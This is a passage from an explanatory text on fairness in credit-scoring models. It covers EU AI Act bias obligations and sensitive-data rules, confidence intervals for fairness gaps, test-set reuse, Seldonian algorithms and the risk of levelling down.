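Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, including most systems for scoring individuals' creditworthiness, must examine their training, validation and test data for bias and take measures to detect, prevent and correct it. This duty applies even if the provider plans to achieve fairness through constrained training. The Act doesn't set a maximum fairness gap, so a provider that meets the duty must still choose which fairness measure to use.

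According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus postponed these obligations from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety legislation already covers, they now start on 2 August 2028. Listed systems on the market by December 2027 are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards.

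The permission to use sensitive data already applies. It covers "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity and health. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, declares bias detection and correction a substantial public interest, the legal basis that Ntoutsi and colleagues suggested in 2020. The original Act gave the permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The new Article 4a extends it to organisations that use such systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias.

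Several of its conditions affect the choice of method:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- Other parties may not receive or access the sensitive data.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

A data publisher relying on Article 4a therefore cannot send ethnicity to its users so that they can constrain their own models. It has to repair the records itself and leave out the ethnicity column. A lender that trains its own model can use ethnicity either to repair the data or to constrain training, but the deletion rule is easier to follow with a one-off correction than with a model that needs every future applicant's ethnicity. The article also covers only data processing, so it doesn't authorize a lender to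 apply different standards to different groups.

Sex and age are not special categories, so ordinary data protection rules govern their use. A European lender may find it much easier to correct a gap between men and women than one between ethnic groups.

### Whether a lottery is acceptable

Constrained training can meet a limit exactly with the least added error if a lottery is acceptable. Without a lottery, the result depends on how finely the features distinguish people. With only two credit bands, ruling out the lottery raised the lender's error from 29.2% to 46.8%, but with an exact credit score, grid search would probably find a single model close to the limit. Reweighing and relabelling also produce a deterministic model, but it usually doesn't meet a particular limit.

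Some public institutions use lotteries. Students in Montgomery County qualify for one through standardised tests, and those from more affluent schools need higher scores to enter. The school district calls this a "colorblind lottery". US lenders face a further difficulty because they must give refused applicants specific reasons, and an unlucky draw is unrelated to the applicant's finances.

### Testing on untouched records

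The developer tests the finished model the same way whichever method produced it. Before any repair or training, the developer sets aside a random sample of original records with each person's group and label. The finished model then scores these people exactly as it will score future applicants. If new applicants' features will be transformed before scoring, the developer applies the same transformation to the test features, but doesn't reweight, resample or relabel the test records.

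Suppose the lender holds out 600 members of group 1 and 400 of group 0, and the model approves 70% and 60% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/600 + 0.60 × 0.40/400) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.06,

or about 4 to 16 points. A measured gap of 10 points therefore doesn't establish that the model meets a 10-point limit. To claim that with 95% confidence, the lender needs the measured gap plus 1.645 standard errors to be below 10 points. With this sample, the measured gap would have to be about 5 points or less.

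Halving the margin takes four times as many records. The table uses the lender's 10-point lottery, which has true positive rates of 90% and 83%. It assumes that the test records have the same mix of groups and labels as the loan data.

| 95% margin of error | Records needed, gap in approval rates | Records needed, gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 3 points | 4,100 | 6,000 |
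| 2 points | 9,100 | 13,500 |
| 1 point | 36,500 | 54,100 |

A small group sharply increases the number of records needed. If group 0 made up 5% of applicants, a 3-point margin for approval rates would take about 21,400 randomly chosen records, or about 3,800 if the two groups were sampled in equal numbers. Comparing every pair among four groups, with 95% confidence in all six comparisons at once, takes about 80% more records per group than a single comparison.

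A lender that uses a lottery can get a more precise estimate from the same sample by averaging each person's probability of approval instead of drawing a result. For the lender's lottery, this narrows the margin of error from 6.0 points to 4.4. The remaining uncertainty comes from which applicants happened to be in the sample.

### Why a test set wears out

These calculations assume that the test records had no influence on the model. Suppose a developer tests 20 models that all have a true gap of just over 10 points. Each has at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one passes would be up to 64%. Similar models tested on the same people tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that chance. Even so, the developer can no longer claim 95% confidence in a model chosen because it passed.

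One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the planned tests. With 20 tests, each model must pass at the 0.25% level, which requires almost three times as many records for the same margin. The correction remains valid even if the developer designs each new model after the last one fails, provided the developer sees only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. The developer then designs each new model knowing only that all the earlier ones failed. If the developer sees the measured gaps, later models can fit chance patterns in the test set, and the correction is no longer valid.

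It is simpler to choose weights, multipliers and thresholds on separate validation records and to use the test set only once. If the model fails that test, the next attempt must be tested on new records.

### Methods that can refuse to return a model

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build the test into the training algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user states a limit and an acceptable probability of failure, such as 5%. The algorithm then works as follows:

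1. Split the data into a training part and a safety part.
2. Use the training part to find an accurate model that looks likely to pass the safety test.
3. On the safety part, calculate an upper confidence bound for the model's disparity.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the lender's safety part has 600 people from one group and 400 from the other, and the limit is 10 points. A model with a true gap of 10 points has about a 5% chance of passing, and one with a true gap of 5 points passes about half the time. The algorithm therefore has to target a gap well below the limit. If it targets 2 points, the model passes about five times in six, but its error is 31.6% instead of 29.2%.

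These figures rely on a normal approximation. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need one, but its margin for this sample is 7.9 points, so the measured gap would have to be 2.1 points or less to pass. Thomas and colleagues offer both kinds of test.

The guarantee is that the algorithm will rarely return a model that breaks the limit, which doesn't mean that 95% of the models it returns meet the limit. If every candidate had a true gap above the limit, few would pass the test, but all of those few would break the limit. Rerunning the algorithm on the same safety records after a failure also voids the guarantee, for the same reason as any other reuse of a test set.

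Later work applies the idea to both routes. *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) tests a learned representation instead of a classifier and aims to limit unfairness in every model trained on it. This suits a data publisher. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the safety test for specified changes in the population.

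### Signs of failure

If the repaired training data are fair but the test result is not, the learner probably still uses differences in the features, as it did after reweighing on the loan data. The developer can adjust the weights until the predictions meet the limit, or constrain the learner. After a feature repair, it is worth checking first whether new records get the same transformation.

If the model meets its constraint in training but not on the test records, it has probably overfitted, as Deng and colleagues' image network did. It may help to use a simpler model, collect more records from the smallest group, or choose the multipliers on validation records. A difference of a few points may be only sampling error, so the developer should compare it with the test's margin of error before changing anything.

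A model can also pass every test of the gap by making people worse off, which researchers call levelling down. To detect this, the developer has to compare each group's rates with the unconstrained model's on the same test records. The lender can achieve equal opportunity in two different ways.

| Rule | True positive rate, group 1 | True positive rate, group 0 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 90% | 70% | 19.6% |
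| Refuse 93 more of group 1's high band | 70% | 70% | 24.7% |
| Approve 192 more of group 0's low band | 90% | 90% | 34.0% |

The error-minimising solution is to refuse 93 people, which helps nobody in group 0 and, in the US, could expose the lender to a claim like the one New Haven lost.

The developer can prevent this by setting a minimum rate as well as a maximum gap. For example, if both true positive rates were fixed at 85%, the lender would refuse about 23 more members of group 1 and approve 144 more of group 0, and the error would be 31.7%. Minimum true positive rates are linear conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues' algorithm can include them. Plain reweighing and relabelling have no setting for a minimum rate, so after those repairs the developer can only check each group's rates on the test records.
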